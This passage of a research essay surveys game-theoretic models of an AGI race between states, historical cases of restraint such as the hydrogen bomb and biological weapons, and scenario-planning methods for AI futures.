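The surprising result concerns information. With two teams, µ at 2 and enmity at 1, the formulas give the following chances of disaster:

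- 0 percent if the teams know nothing about anyone's capability
- 33 percent if each team knows only its own
- 42 percent if each team knows everyone's.

A team that knows its own capability takes risks to compensate if it is weak, and can be careful if it is strong. When everyone's capability is public, even a strong team takes risks if its closest rival is nearly as capable. More information does not always increase the risk. With µ and enmity both at 0.5, the risk is 78 percent when each team knows only its own capability and 67 percent when all capabilities are public. It is lowest, at 50 percent, when teams don't know any capabilities, including their own.

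In 2013 Armstrong and colleagues thought that real teams were close to knowing nothing, because nobody knew how hard it would be to build AI or which approach would work. Laboratories now compare their AI systems on public tests, so they are closer to the case where everyone knows everything. But Armstrong's model covers only the risk of an accident. The political scientist Sarah Kreps is more worried about war. She argues in *Racing Toward Clarity*, her chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), that a long period in which states are unsure of each other's progress invites miscalculation, and that a faster and more open race could be more stable. In the same volume Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher, replies that speed itself is the danger because it rewards cutting corners. Openness could plausibly make war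 less likely but accidents more likely.

The 2013 model assumes that every team builds AI and that a disaster is never worse than losing to a bitter enemy. It can therefore show what makes a race more or less dangerous, but not whether a country would do better to stay out.

### RAND's two worlds

Abraham and colleagues model a choice closer to the one governments face. Each of two countries develops AGI either at a normal pace or at an accelerated pace that gives less priority to safety. The first to develop it receives a benefit, A, and the other receives a smaller benefit, B. If both choose the same pace, each has a 50 percent chance of being first. If only one accelerates, the other's chance falls to x. If either accelerates, the added danger reduces both countries' payoffs by c.

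The game is a prisoner's dilemma if (0.5 − x)(A − B) is greater than c, and a coordination game if it is smaller. Suppose coming first is worth 100 (A), coming second is worth 20 (B), and a careful country has a 30 percent chance (x) of beating an accelerating rival. Accelerating against a careful rival then raises a country's chance of coming first from 50 to 70 percent, which is worth 0.2 × 80 = 16. If the shared cost (c) is 10, the country gains by accelerating. If the shared cost is 20, it loses by accelerating, so two careful countries would have no reason to change course.

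In this model, a country should always accelerate if its rival does, however great the harm, because one accelerating country is enough to cause the whole danger and the second loses nothing more by joining in. The RAND paper acknowledges that the game would change if two accelerating countries were more dangerous than one. In the example above, that extra danger made holding back the best choice when the chances of control were 0.4 and 0.2.

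Abraham and colleagues also let the countries choose repeatedly. In an ordinary prisoner's dilemma with a known number of rounds, neither side has a reason to cooperate in the last round, so neither has a reason to cooperate in the round before, and so on back to the start. If neither side knows when the game will end, the threat of future punishment can keep both cooperating. The RAND game, though, ends when AGI arrives, which could happen in any round.

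Let r be the chance that a round passes without AGI. If each country has to pick one pace and stick to it, both will stay careful as long as

((1 − r)/r) × ((0.5 − x)(A − B) − c) < C − F.

C is what a careful country earns from ordinary AI in each round when its rival is also careful, and F is what it would earn by accelerating instead. In the example where accelerating brings a gain of 16 and a loss of 10, the net gain is 6. For cooperation to hold in that example, C has to exceed F by about 0.7 if the chance of AGI in each round is 10 percent, and by 6 if the chance is 50 percent. Cooperation therefore becomes harder as AGI seems closer, which is a reason to seek an agreement early.

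This condition is hard to meet, because a country that rushes will usually have better products to sell. A careful country might still earn more if rushed products caused accidents and a public backlash. The condition is easier to meet if each country threatens to rush permanently once the other does. Then, when AGI is unlikely in any one round, each country only needs to earn more when both are careful than when both rush. But the threat works only if each country can tell when the other has started rushing.

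### When one side is ahead

The RAND model treats the two countries as equals. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, a preprint that has not been through peer review, give one of them a lead. A country that races runs a 15 percent risk of catastrophe in their model, a figure they choose on the basis of surveys of experts. A country that pauses avoids the risk but loses ground, so one with a large enough lead can pause and still come first. They find four possible "worlds":

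- Safe Harmony: catastrophe would be so costly that both countries pause.
- Preemption: both race, because each fears the other's victory more than catastrophe.
- Trust: each pauses if it expects the other to, as in a stag hunt.
- Subversion: the leader pauses, but the country behind sees a chance to overtake it and races.

Countries are most tempted to race when they are nearly level, as the United States and China roughly are if the American lead is only a few months. A wider lead would make it safer for the United States to pause, as Amodei hopes, but it would not necessarily make China pause too. In the Subversion world, the country that is behind takes the risks, and both countries suffer if its AI gets out of control.

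A mutual pause also becomes more likely if the winner would gain a smaller advantage. Doubt about whether superintelligence can be built at all has the same effect, because neither country can then be confident that a sprint would succeed. The prize and progress premises therefore affect the outcome even when nobody knows whether they are true.

Roussel and colleagues believe the world is moving towards conditions in which a pause would make sense, because people increasingly see uncontrolled AI as dangerous. They cite several polls and a 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause, which gathered more than 30,000 signatures. This evidence shows how researchers and the public feel, but presidents and party leaders will make the decision. Two of the paper's seven authors are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which published the letter and campaigns for a ban on developing superintelligence.

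### Do the reasons for racing argue against it?

The usual case for racing assumes that the winner would gain a decisive military advantage, and that governments know this and want to survive. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) accepts both assumptions and argues that they make a race extremely dangerous.

The first danger Katzke and Futerman describe is war. An AI would give its owner a decisive advantage only if it could defeat rivals' nuclear deterrents. If China saw the United States close to building such an AI, it would have reason to attack American data centres or chip factories before the work was finished, perhaps with cyberattacks or limited conventional strikes. Katzke and Futerman see only three ways to avoid this risk. China might not understand the stakes, but then there would be no Chinese project to race against. The United States might keep its project secret,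 but the project would be too big to hide. Or China might expect to win, which would mean the race was so close that neither side could spare time for safety. China could also steal the technology instead of attacking, which would erase the American lead.

*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), another RAND paper, reaches a similar result by treating the rivalry as a single prisoner's dilemma. In this model, the two economies grow fastest if the countries cooperate, but each country's best policy is to sabotage the other.

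The second danger in *The Manhattan Trap* is loss of control. A country could gain a decisive advantage only if AI improved very suddenly, because rivals could keep up with gradual progress. But a sudden leap would also leave researchers the least time to learn how to control the AI. The third danger is to the winner's own political system. Whoever controlled an AI that could overpower every foreign army could probably also overpower the rest of their own country, so an American victory could end the democracy it was supposed to protect.

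For these reasons Katzke and Futerman call the contest a trust dilemma. In their example each side gets 10 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the paper's argument requires that the defector get 2 and the other side 0, although the printed table appears to have these two swapped. With those numbers, a country should cooperate if it thinks there is more than a one in nine chance that its rival will, so checks on the rival would not have to be perfect. In the stag hunt worked out earlier, with chances of control of 0.7 and 0.6, holding back is the better choice if there is more than a three in eight chance that the rival will do the same.

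A race can be dangerous without being a trust dilemma. When the chances of control were 0.9 and 0.8, the race was dangerous, but racing was still each side's best choice. *The Manhattan Trap* gets a trust dilemma by assuming that states want security, not dominance. Suppose winning is worth 0 instead of 10, because it only removes a threat, while losing is still worth −10. Racing alone then brings 0 − 4 = −4, which is worse than holding back too. If both race, each faces an even chance of 0 or −10 when control holds, so each gets 0.8 × −5 − 8 = −12, against −13 for holding back while the other side races. This turns the prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt. Countries that race only out of fear can stop together, but countries that also want to dominate may not be able to. *The Manhattan Trap* quotes Amodei calling in 2024 for democracies to achieve "robust military superiority" through AI,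 a goal that is hard to describe as security alone.

*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* calculates that the race changes from a prisoner's dilemma to a stag hunt when the chance of losing control rises above W/(W + D), where W is the value of winning and D is the harm from losing control. If losing control is nine times as bad as winning is good, the threshold is 10 percent. Amodei and Elon Musk have both put the risk at 10 percent or more. The post quotes a writer who argued that deterrence fails unless the chance of doom is "well north of 50%", but this is true only for someone who thinks losing control is no worse than winning is good.

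A commenter on the post suggested that superintelligence might let people live far longer. A leader who expects to die of old age could therefore value winning much more highly than the country does, and would accept more danger as a result.

Another objection is that the prize may be smaller than either side believes. The political scientist James Fearon, writing in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, doubts that AGI could defeat a nuclear deterrent. Nobody could test such an attack in advance, and the defender could use decoys, move its weapons and keep its systems off networks. If he is right, a country with nuclear weapons could lose the race and still be safe from invasion. In the example with chances of control of 0.9 and 0.8, reducing the winner's gain and the loser's loss from 10 to 4 makes holding back the best choice whatever the rival does. Racing alone yields 3.6 − 4 = −0.4,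 and holding back against a racer yields −7.6 instead of −8. However, Karl Mueller warns in the same volume that a country might attack a rival's AI programme because it feared a disarming strike, even if no such strike was possible.

### People can race without having a reason to

Katja Grace, who surveys AI researchers for the research group AI Impacts, distinguishes what people are doing from what would benefit them. In *AI as a Trojan horse race* (Grace, 2026), she compares AI developers to chess champions who mistakenly play aggressive chess at an event where all the prizes are for checkers. Similarly, cities might rush to drag wooden horses through their gates before their enemies could, without knowing whether the horses held treasure or soldiers.

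Grace thinks the distinction matters because people use the race to justify imposing serious risks on others and giving up on persuading rivals to slow down. Both justifications depend on racing being in the rivals' interest. If it is not, rivals might stop once convinced of that.

In a 2023 essay for TIME, Grace argued that even a selfish competitor might not benefit from racing to build AI. In an ordinary arms race one side can get ahead and win, but in AI the winner may be the AI itself. She compared the race to a crowd on thin ice with riches on the far shore. Everyone could get across by stepping carefully, but one person reasons that someone else, Bob, might run, and that it would be safer to run first, taking more care than Bob would.

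According to Grace, the best choice depends on how much safety a slower pace adds, how far one side's caution protects everyone, how bad it is to come second, how much each extra racer increases the danger, and how the others respond. She does not estimate any of these, so her argument shows that a race can be a mistake but not whether the AI race is one.

### Racing to avoid certain defeat

*The Manhattan Trap* gives an example in which a state races despite the danger. The United States sees a 10 percent chance that it would lose control of a superintelligence it built, and a 20 percent chance that China will build one if it does not. It considers these outcomes equally bad, so it builds one. An agreement would change this decision only if it brought the chance of a Chinese superintelligence below 10 percent.

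Tan (2025) makes a general argument in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*. A catastrophe would hurt the country that waited as much as the one that caused it, so waiting doesn't protect a country if its rival is going to deploy AGI anyway. The harm from a catastrophe is then the same whether the country goes first or second, so it doesn't affect the choice between them.

In Tan's model, a safe AGI is worth V, deploying it costs I, the chance that it is safe is π, and a catastrophe does D of harm to each side. If the winner takes everything, going first is worth πV − (1 − π)D − I, and going second is worth −(1 − π)D. The difference is πV − I, so a country deploys once V is above I/π, however large D is. If it considered only whether deployment was worth the risk to itself, it would wait until V was above (I + (1 − π)D)/π.

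Tan calls the range between these two values the "suicide region". If π is 0.5, I is 10 and D is 100, a country would deploy an AGI worth more than 20, even though the risk is worth taking only above 120. If D rises to 1,000, the country still deploys above 20, but the risk is worth taking only above 1,020. A worse catastrophe therefore widens the range in which countries deploy against their own interests. An article from the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, makes the same argument informally, saying that states will race even when a catastrophe is likely, because they see guaranteed defeat as worse.

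A country that believes it is more careful than its rival has an even stronger reason to hurry. If its own AGI would be safe 60 percent of the time and the rival's only 50 percent, going first reduces the expected loss from catastrophe by 10 when D is 100. That covers the cost of deployment in this example, so the country would go ahead even if the AGI brought no other benefit. Tan calls this the "saviour premium". The person on the ice who plans to run more carefully than Bob is reasoning the same way.

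The mathematics is sound, but it covers a narrower choice than the other models do. Tan compares going first with letting the rival go first, and leaves out the option of both sides waiting. He says he is analysing a race already under way, whereas Abraham and colleagues analyse the choice before it starts. If the rival would also wait, waiting prevents the catastrophe, so the harm from the catastrophe no longer cancels out of the comparison. Nor does it cancel out if two racers are more dangerous than one. The argument therefore explains why a country would not stop alone, but it does not rule out two countries stopping together.

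Tan also expects that smaller disasters would not slow the race, because the winner would still take everything. Neither government agreed to slow development after the accidents of 2026, which gives this prediction some support.

Tan proposes two ways to change the payoffs. The first is to require a developer to post a deposit, which it would lose if it deployed an AGI without a safety certificate. The deposit would have to be twice the cost of the catastrophe to remove the suicide region completely. Tan admits that this is impossible, but a smaller deposit would still help. The second is for the winner to share the prize. With the numbers above, the loser would need about 45 percent of it, but nobody could force a winner with a decisive strategic advantage to pay.

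Tan thinks that checking on each other's progress would help only for a time. While both countries were far from AGI, each could see that it was safe to slow down. Once one came close, the other would know it was about to lose and might rush out an unsafe system. Armstrong and colleagues similarly found that teams cut corners when they know their rivals are nearly level.

*Racing to Ruin* (2026) models a race in which both sides can stop. Companies push forward a shared technological frontier, and the further it moves, the greater the risk of a disaster that would hit all of them. When the risk is high compared with profits, each company wants to stop if and only if its rivals do. If they could clearly observe each other's decisions, they could stop together. But when news of a rival's decision arrives late or is unreliable, the race becomes a war of attrition, in which each company keeps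 going and hopes the others will stop first.

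## Have rival powers held back from a powerful technology before?

In the models, two rivals can sometimes stop together, but we have to look at history to learn whether governments have ever done so. We also have to consider events that never happened. For example, the claim that the United States could have done without the hydrogen bomb depends on what would have happened if President Truman had decided differently.

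### How to judge a historical "what if"

Researchers call a claim of this kind a counterfactual. In 1996 the political scientists Philip Tetlock and Aaron Belkin proposed six criteria for judging one, which Virmajoki (2020) discusses in *Squeezing Water out of Stones. On Historical Counterfactuals*. A good counterfactual should

- name a single cause and its supposed effect
- link them by principles that contradict neither each other nor the imagined change
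- alter as few well-established facts as possible
- agree with well-established theory
- agree with known statistical patterns
- rest on principles that researchers can test against other events.

Imagining Napoleon with missiles fails the third criterion. The second is easier to break by accident. The economist Robert Fogel claimed that without railways, the American economy would have grown only slightly more slowly in the nineteenth century. One argument for this was that someone would have invented the petrol engine earlier. Jon Elster objected that inventors capable of producing cars fifty years early would have produced railways too.

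The historian Niall Ferguson later suggested a stricter rule, that historians should consider only options that there is evidence people considered at the time. The rule suits the question of whether a race was avoidable, because people could hardly have chosen an option that occurred to none of them. Virmajoki doubts that imagined changes to history always have to be small, because even a far-fetched one can reveal causes. But he agrees that small changes are the right way to show that events could easily have gone differently.

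These rules don't settle arguments. Tetlock and Belkin worried that each school of thought could "foster its own favorite set of supporting counterfactuals", and nobody can rerun history to see who is right. In *Did Sino-American Relations Have to Deteriorate?*, Scoblic, Karvetski and Tetlock (2021) instead asked how much a different past would change what analysts now expect. They interviewed 15 experts on relations between the United States and China, sorted expert opinion into four schools, and estimated how likely each school would consider five possible futures. Then they repeated the estimates for four altered pasts, including one in which Washington had pressed Taiwan harder to prepare its defences. For the school most worried about China, that change lowered the estimated chance of China lashing out militarily within ten years only from 39 to 32 percent.

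Scoblic and his colleagues supplied these numbers themselves, based on what the experts had said and written, and they describe the study as a pilot. The study measures beliefs about history more than history itself. Still, it is a useful warning for anyone looking for the moment when a race became unavoidable, because a famous decision may have changed very little.

### The race for the atomic bomb

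German chemists discovered nuclear fission in the winter of 1938–39, and within eighteen months physicists in several countries understood that it might make a bomb possible. The historian Mark Walker considers the American and German projects comparable until the summer of 1942. By then the German army had decided that the research could not affect the outcome of the war and had handed it to a civilian agency. Werner Heisenberg, the project's best-known physicist, persuaded the government to keep funding the research, though he did not promise a bomb in time.

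Germany never scaled up its nuclear programme, although accounts of this episode often describe it as scaling back. The research continued with strong support from the armaments minister, Albert Speer, while the Americans built enormous factories and a secret laboratory at Los Alamos. Reed (2025) writes in *Mark Walker, Hitler's Atomic Bomb*, a review of Walker's latest book, that German scientists came "nowhere close" to a weapon.

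American fear of a German bomb peaked at almost the same time as Germany chose not to build one. In June 1942 Arthur Compton, who ran the atomic research at the University of Chicago, warned that if the Germans knew what the Americans knew, "they should be dropping fission bombs on us in 1943". He had no intelligence about the German project. He reasonably assumed that German physicists were as capable as his own, but he also assumed, wrongly, that their government would decide to build a bomb. His warning also helped his case for speeding up the American work.

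Better information about the German programme came slowly, and people were even slower to accept it. By the end of 1943 British intelligence had concluded that the programme was making no real progress towards a bomb. It had a spy in Germany, could easily trace Heisenberg's movements, and saw no sign of the industrial plants that a bomb would need. General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, replied in January 1944 that he could not treat this as final while any real doubt remained. In November 1944 an Allied mission that had examined captured German laboratories and documents reached the same conclusion, but Groves was still not entirely convinced.

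*Are you really in a race?* pairs this story with the "missile gap" of the late 1950s, when American experts believed the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles, though it had only a handful. In both cases, capable and well-meaning people urged their country to race against a rival that had decided not to race. The same argument appears in a 2022 article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, with the concession that racing is not always a mistake.

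The smallest change that might have prevented the atomic race is better intelligence about Germany. If a reliable agent had told Washington in the summer of 1942 that Germany was not building a bomb, Compton's argument for haste would have collapsed, and the project might have stayed small. But later events suggest that good news about a rival isn't always enough to stop a project. By June 1944 Henry Stimson, the Secretary of War, was telling congressmen about the race with Germany in the past tense, yet the work continued, with Japan as the target. Joseph Rotblat was the only scientist who left Los Alamos once the German threat had faded. Stopping in 1942 would have been easier, though, because the government had not yet spent a fortune on the bomb, as it had by 1944.

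Compton was wrong about Germany, but building the bomb may still have been the right decision given what he knew. Nobody in 1942 could rule out a Nazi bomb, and even a small chance of one might have justified the Manhattan Project. The episode weakens the rival premise more narrowly, by showing that governments can race hard against a country that isn't racing, and that its inactivity is very difficult to prove to them. Evidence about China's intentions today is just as indirect.

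### The hydrogen bomb

After the Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in August 1949, American officials had to decide whether to pursue the hydrogen bomb, a far more powerful weapon that nobody yet knew how to build. That October the Atomic Energy Commission's scientific advisers, led by J. Robert Oppenheimer, opposed an all-out effort. Two of them, Enrico Fermi and Isidor Rabi, proposed inviting other countries to join the United States in a pledge not to develop the weapon. They thought that any country that broke the pledge would have to test its bomb, that instruments would probably detect the test, and that the United States already had enough atomic bombs to retaliate.

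Only a few people took part in the debate over the hydrogen bomb, and most of it was secret. When Truman asked the five atomic energy commissioners for their opinions in November 1949, two were in favour, two were against and one was in between, according to Time's *The H-Bomb Delay*. In January 1950 Klaus Fuchs, a physicist who had worked at Los Alamos, confessed to spying for the Soviet Union. A few days later a committee of three met to advise the president, worried that Fuchs might have given Moscow a head start. The secretaries of state and defense voted to go ahead, the chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission voted against, and Truman announced his decision that afternoon.

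Fuchs had probably given away little of value. An article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2025) points out that Edward Teller's group at Los Alamos was on the wrong track when Fuchs worked there, so he could only have passed on its mistaken assumptions and unfinished calculations. The article argues that the American tests helped the Soviet Union more, by prodding it to catch up and giving it information it needed to copy the weapon. Soviet designers later denied learning anything useful from the tests. If the article is right, the hydrogen bomb is an early example of the leakage that Arbel and Tokson describe in AI.

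Advisers tried again in 1952, when Oppenheimer chaired a State Department panel on disarmament. Its members included Vannevar Bush, who had directed American military research during the war, and Allen Dulles of the CIA. The US State Department's *Minutes of Meeting With the Panel of Consultants on Disarmament* (1952) list Paul Nitze, the department's head of policy planning, among the officials who met the panel on 6 May. The panel favoured postponing the first hydrogen bomb test and seeking an agreement with Moscow that neither side would test one. The administration refused, and on 1 November the United States exploded its first hydrogen device, called Mike, in the Pacific.

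The standstill does well on most of the criteria for a counterfactual. It changes a single decision, and senior advisers proposed it at the time. It also would not have required Soviet leaders to let in inspectors, because each side could have watched for the other's tests from a distance. It is less clear how Moscow would have responded. An essay in The New York Review of Books argues that "a great opportunity for workable arms control may have been missed", and notes that neither government ever asked the other whether there was an alternative. But Andrei Sakharov, who helped design the Soviet bomb, wrote in his memoirs that Stalin would have seen American restraint as either a trick or a sign of weakness.

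Historians still disagree about whether a US-Soviet standstill on the hydrogen bomb could have worked, and the evidence doesn't allow a firm answer. Stalin died in March 1953, four months after Mike, the first US test of a full-scale thermonuclear device, so a standstill would soon have depended on different leaders. But Soviet scientists had been working on the weapon since before Truman announced the US program in January 1950, and they tested a partly thermonuclear bomb in August 1953.

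Suppose Sakharov was right and American restraint would not have slowed the Soviet Union at all. The Soviets would still have exploded their first full hydrogen bomb in November 1955. If the United States had waited for the Soviet test of August 1953 and then repeated its work of 1950 to 1952, it would have had its own by the spring of 1956. It would probably have been quicker, because the Soviet test would have united Washington behind a much larger programme. Misplaced trust would therefore likely have left the United States a few months behind, while it still had far more atomic bombs than the Soviet Union.

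American leaders could not have known those dates in 1950, but the example shows that restraint doesn't always require trust. A country can safely wait if it can see what its rival is doing and catch up before the gap becomes dangerous. People debating the bomb in the 1940s and 1950s often saw only two choices, building it or failing to stop others from building it. *In any light*, Galison and Bernstein's history of the scientists' role, opens with a quoted claim that if such a bomb was possible, "it is out of our powers to prevent it", and that people could only delay it. A delay may still be worthwhile if it lasts long enough for a government to change or for two sides to agree on a test ban.

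### Biological weapons

In November 1969 President Nixon renounced biological weapons and ordered the destruction of the American stockpile, without waiting for the Soviet Union to do the same. This is the clearest of the three cases of restraint, because the United States already had the weapons and gave them up. The country also lost fairly little military strength by doing so, because nuclear weapons already deterred an attack and military planners thought germs slow and unpredictable on a battlefield. Scientists who lobbied for the decision also argued that American research might show poorer countries how to make a cheap weapon of mass destruction.

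The Biological Weapons Convention followed in 1972. It banned countries from developing, producing or stockpiling these weapons, but it included no inspections. A government that suspected cheating could complain to the United Nations Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention and then secretly expanded its weapons programme. It hid much of the work inside Biopreparat, an organisation that officially developed medicines and vaccines. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people, and Soviet officials blamed tainted meat. Moscow did not admit to the programme until 1992. AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?* cites the programme as the best example of a government doing in secret what most people consider unethical. Ken Alibek, a former deputy head of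 Biopreparat, wrote that he and his colleagues had never believed Nixon's announcement that the United States was ending its own programme, and assumed the Americans were hiding their work too.

Imagining the same treaty with inspectors added probably violates the second of Tetlock and Belkin's criteria, because the Soviet government of the time consistently refused intrusive inspections on its territory and might not have signed. A weaker system of checks is a more plausible alternative. It is hard to say how much those checks would have caught, since a laboratory that grows bacteria for vaccines looks much like one that grows them for weapons.

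People who doubt that an AI agreement could work have good reason to cite this case. The Soviet Union broke its promise on a large scale for about two decades, and the United States could not prove it. Even so, the United States did not restart its own programme, because a secret Soviet lead in germ warfare did not threaten it with defeat while it had nuclear weapons.

Whether restraint in AI could survive cheating depends on how much a country could gain by cheating before anyone noticed. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) argues that an AI agreement between the United States and China would hold only while each country could still respond to the other's secret advance. In both the hydrogen bomb and germ warfare cases, the country that held back would have had time to respond. If AI systems could improve themselves very quickly, there might be much less time.

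### Collecting cases of restraint

Three cases are too few to show how often governments hold back, and some researchers have looked for more. Matthijs Maas, who studies AI governance, describes many examples in Verfassungsblog's *Paths Untaken* (2022). Governments began or considered between 31 and 38 nuclear weapons programmes and abandoned most of them. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union all gave up on radiological "death dust". Teller's plans for a 10-gigaton bomb, some 670,000 times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima, never got past the design stage. Maas's wider collection has about 160 possible cases of restraint, though he says that many need much more investigation.

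Maas believes that people underestimate how common restraint is because they remember the weapons that governments built more than the ones they rejected. When people do remember a rejected technology, they tend to assume that it would never have worked, and that governments would have raced to build it if they had a real chance of succeeding. Maas finds some cases where officials did think a technology unworkable or too expensive, others where bureaucratic quarrels stopped it, and a few where treaties, public pressure or concern about the risks seem to have mattered.

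The argument depends on sorting the cases into these groups, which is difficult. Electric cars had as large a share of the American market as petrol cars in the 1900s. Maas attributes their decline to drivers who thought petrol cars more masculine and wanted to go touring, but weak batteries could explain it just as well. A 10-gigaton bomb may have had no military use. We can learn little from such cases about whether a government would give up something it badly wanted.

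AI Impacts, the research group where Katja Grace works, has tried to avoid this problem with a narrower definition. AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* collects cases in which someone could have expected to gain a lot from a technology but held back because of harm that would mainly fall on others. By late 2023 its researchers had investigated three:

| Technology | Estimated value given up | What held it back |
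|---|---|---|
| Geoengineering to cool the planet | $1–10 trillion a year by mid-century | Opposition from scientists and environmental groups |
| Nuclear power, in some countries | $1–10 billion and 1,000–10,000 lives a year | Accidents, public protest and costly regulation |
| Infecting volunteers to test vaccines | $1–10 trillion and 100,000–1 million lives, for COVID-19 | Medical ethics boards |

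The sums are large, but it isn't clear who could have collected them. AI Impacts calls this the biggest reason to doubt that anyone in its cases resisted a strong temptation. A faster vaccine would have saved many lives but might not have made its manufacturer any richer. None of the three cases is a contest between military powers. Italy could ban nuclear power without fearing that nuclear power would let France dictate terms to it. *Incentivized technologies not pursued*, the group's list, includes nuclear, chemical and biological weapons only among the cases it has not yet investigated.

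Both collections also have a selection problem. AI Impacts finds its cases by brainstorming, asking people and searching related writing, then picks promising ones to study. This is a sensible way to learn how restraint works, but it can't show how often restraint happens. Even if all 160 of Maas's candidates proved genuine, the rate of restraint would be 80 percent if they came from 200 tempting technologies, but 1.6 percent if they came from 10,000. Nobody has counted the tempting technologies that people went on to build, and nobody knows how many abandoned projects left no public record.

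The studies are more useful for explaining why technologies get held back. AI Impacts found that regulators often block a technology because they take the blame for approving harmful ones and get little credit for approving good ones. It also found that limiting the use of a technology slows its development. For example, nuclear plants were getting cheaper with experience until about 1970, when regulation and protest led companies to build fewer of them, so they had fewer chances to learn how to build them better.

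### Where AI differs from weapons

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Many stress the differences. A nuclear weapon has one purpose, while the same AI model can write software, design drugs and help an army choose targets. Governments controlled nuclear research from early on, but private companies lead in AI and earn money from each new model. AI also changes faster, and there has been no AI equivalent of Hiroshima to convince governments of the danger.

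Commercial value probably matters most. Maas notes that restraint was easier when a technology needed many years of work before it could make money, when a single institution controlled it, or when the public disliked it. AI developers have products to sell at every stage, and several companies would carry on if one stopped. Nixon could give up biological weapons without closing an industry with hundreds of millions of customers. Governments could try to ban only the most dangerous AI systems, but they would have to agree on which systems those are.

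Monitoring is also harder, though perhaps not hopeless. AI Impacts points out that anyone can tell when a company is building a nuclear reactor, but a data centre that trains an AI may look the same as one that updates a search engine. Several of the works that Hatz reviews therefore propose tracking advanced chips, much as inspectors track uranium. In one of them, Mauricio Baker concludes that this could make the problem no harder than those nuclear inspectors have already handled. But chips give off no radiation, and once a trained model has leaked, controlling chips may no longer stop people from using it. *The Closing Window* (2026) describes a system of restraint that would move all large clusters of chips into monitored data centres and track chip production so that new chips went nowhere else. If catastrophically dangerous models already existed, the system would also have to cover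 small clusters capable of running them.

The risk from nuclear power grows roughly in proportion to the number of plants, so a rule that most companies obey still prevents most of the harm. But if one very capable AI could cause a global disaster, a single developer that ignored the rules would be enough to cause one. Nuclear power's record of regulation is impressive, but a similar record for AI would not be good enough to prevent such a disaster.

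Hatz thinks the comparison is still worth making, partly because we can learn from failures and partly because history shows how much governments have been willing to consider. In 1946 the United States proposed the Baruch Plan, which would have put dangerous nuclear work everywhere under an international body. The Soviet Union rejected it as an attempt to preserve American dominance. A proposal to freeze AI while one country is ahead could fail for the same reason.

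The history weakens the claim that rivals never hold back. Nixon gave up a whole class of weapons, and senior advisers twice offered Truman a serious alternative to the hydrogen bomb. But the history doesn't provide a probability of restraint in AI, because nuclear weapons are a single precedent and the lists of abandoned technologies leave out the ones that people built. Two people who put that probability at 5 percent and 50 percent could agree on every fact about these cases and disagree mostly about how much money and power AI will bring, and how soon one side would notice the other cheating.

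## How do analysts build a set of futures in which a race is only one possibility?

Scenario planners list what could vary in the future, combine the possibilities, and see which combinations contain a race. This method does not depend on past cases. The result depends heavily on what the planners list and what they throw out.

### The two-axis grid

The simplest tool is a grid. Planners choose two important uncertainties, draw them as crossing lines, and write a story for each of the four corners. Wack's disappointing first attempt, made at Shell's French company in 1968, was a grid of this kind. *Methods for Building Scenarios* reports that no surviving notes explain why he chose gas supply and oil policy as his two variables. The whole grid depends on that choice, and readers can't tell from the finished drawing what the planner left out.

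Suppose someone draws a grid for the AI race, with slow or fast progress on one axis and cooperation or rivalry between the United States and China on the other. The race goes in the corner with fast progress and rivalry, but that corner includes very different futures. Developers may or may not be able to control what they build, which in the earlier example of two racing countries was enough to decide whether racing was worthwhile. Inspectors may or may not be able to check a promise to slow down. If each of the five premises can be true or false, there are 2⁵ = 32 combinations, which a grid with four corners can't distinguish.

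The rivalry axis causes another problem because it builds the race into the grid from the start. The grid can't be used to find out whether tension between the two countries will turn into a race, because the author has already decided which corner contains one.

### Nine yes-or-no questions

Morphological analysis can handle more than two uncertainties. Planners list the important ones, give each a few possible values, form every combination, and discard those that contradict themselves. The Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, used this method to develop a set of AI scenarios between August 2024 and April 2025.

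Its staff began with 25 factors that could change a major policy decision. They kept nine that seemed reasonably independent and sat near the middle of the chain of cause and effect. They dropped a public backlash against AI, for example, because it would matter mainly by slowing development or making a treaty more likely. They dropped a decisive strategic advantage because they thought it would probably be a consequence of superintelligence.

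Each of the remaining nine is a statement that is either true or false in a given future:

- AI agents can reliably carry out common office tasks of more than five steps.
- AI can make AI research at least three times as fast.
- Safeguards on closed models and biological design tools prevent large-scale misuse.
- Someone knows how to keep an AI's goals in line with its developer's, even when people can no longer judge its work.
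- The leading American developer is less than a year ahead of the leading Chinese one.
- One developer is at least a year ahead of all its competitors.
- Anyone can download a model trained with more than 10²⁷ calculations.
- The United States and China are in an escalating strategic rivalry over AI.
- At least 20 countries or regions, including the United States, the European Union and China, have a binding agreement that restricts the most advanced AI.

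The rivalry statement is true only if both governments have launched big projects to beat each other to a decisive strategic advantage. A project counts as big if it involves investing more than $10 billion, nationalising AI companies or forming a far-reaching partnership with them. This is narrower than the earlier definition of an AI race. It excludes two companies that skip safety tests to beat each other, and a government that races alone, as the United States did when it feared a German atomic bomb.

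### Counting the futures

Nine yes-or-no factors give 2⁹ = 512 combinations. Half of them, 256, contain a state race, simply because that factor has two values.

Analysts can narrow down the 512 combinations without reading them all. Nine factors form 36 pairs, and each pair has four possible settings, so 144 short checks cover every pair. Discarding one setting of one pair removes a quarter of the original combinations, or 128. The staff worked this way, looking at pairs and triplets before whole futures.

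One of the pairs the analysts discarded was a state race without automated AI research. They reasoned that governments would probably not treat AI as a national security priority unless it was helping to improve itself very quickly. This rule removes 128 combinations, all with a race, and leaves 128 with a race and 256 without.

The project gives three more rules, and applying all four leaves 210 combinations:

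| Combinations discarded | Left with a state race | Left without one | Share with a race |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 256 | 256 | 50% |
| A state race without automated AI research | 128 | 256 | 33% |
| Unsolved alignment without automated AI research | 128 | 192 | 40% |
| A clear front-runner and a narrow American lead, with no treaty | 112 | 168 | 40% |
| Powerful downloadable models without adequate safeguards | 84 | 126 | 40% |

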